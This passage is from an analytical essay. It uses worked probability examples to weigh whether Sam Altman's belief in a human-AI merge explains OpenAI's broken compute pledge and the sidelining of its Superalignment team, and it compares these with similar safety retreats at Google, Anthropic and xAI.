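The numbers in this example are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose that, leaving aside everything Altman has written, the odds that he believes in a merge are even (1 to 1, or 50%). Suppose also that a leader with the belief would break a promise like the compute pledge with probability 0.6, and a leader without it with probability 0.5, since both would be short of chips and worried about competitors. The broken pledge then raises the odds to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, so it is very weak evidence that he believes in a merge.

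Suppose a leader with the belief would have his company fund a brain-interface start-up with probability 0.3, and a leader without it would do so with probability 0.03. OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs then raises the odds to 0.3/0.03 = 10, or a probability of about 91%. The 0.03 may be too low for Altman, because OpenAI often does business with companies he has a stake in. If it were 0.1, the odds would be 3 and the probability 75%, which is still much stronger support than the pledge provides.

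But this is only evidence that Altman holds the belief. It doesn't help us tell whether the belief affected safety. Even if we were certain that he held it, 60 of 100 leaders like him would break the pledge, and 50 of those 60 would have broken it anyway if the belief never makes anyone keep a promise they would otherwise have broken. The belief would therefore have made the difference in only 10 of the 60 cases, or about 17%. That figure wouldn't change if OpenAI bought more brain-interface companies. Only evidence about the decision itself, such as an email or a witness, could change it.

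Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A leader who feared a war between species might be more careful than most to keep a promise about alignment, and break it with probability 0.4. The odds would then fall to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, a probability of 44%, and the broken pledge would be slight evidence against his believing in a merge. Both 0.4 and 0.6 follow from things Altman has written, so there is no obvious way to choose between them.

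### Did labs with other kinds of leaders do the same?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all weakened their commitments, whether or not their leaders wanted a merge. That is what one would expect if competition, rather than belief in a merge, were the main cause, though four companies are too few to prove much. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are not known for wanting a merge. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking an international commitment. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Musk, who does want to join brains to computers, missed his own deadline in 2025 for publishing a safety framework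 at his company xAI. Campbell agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though only in her "speculative opinion", TechCrunch reported.

### Could the belief matter without leaving a record?

There is still a serious case that Altman's belief in a merge explains what OpenAI did. Two teams might want the same 5,000 chips, one to study whether a future superintelligence would deceive its makers and the other to make ChatGPT faster. A chief executive who pictures humans and AI growing together over decades may find the first request less urgent than would one who pictures a sudden takeover. Nobody would need to mention merging, and the minutes would record only that ChatGPT needed the chips. Over several years he would also hire and promote people who shared his sense of urgency, and the others would gradually leave. Altman came close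 to describing this when he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety.

Altman's view of the future probably also mattered more after November 2023, because three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Sutskever, one of the three who left, led the Superalignment team and had also lost his influence in the company.

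However, one could make the same case for other beliefs of Altman's. His general optimism about technology would also make the risk of a takeover seem less urgent, and he has expressed that optimism far more often than his hopes for a merge. The belief in a merge would also have had to influence other people, because McGrew and Murati reportedly helped to turn down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, and neither is known for wanting a merge.

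In 2024 OpenAI closed the team that worked on controlling superintelligence and kept its framework for testing whether models could help people make weapons or hack computers. This fits Altman's belief in a merge. Somebody who trusted a merge to prevent a conflict between humans and AI would worry less about controlling superintelligence, but just as much about terrorists using AI to make a virus, since a merge would not stop them. However, a company that was mainly worried about its customers and legal bills would have made the same choice, because people could already misuse the models it was selling, and nobody was about to sue it over superintelligence, which did not exist.
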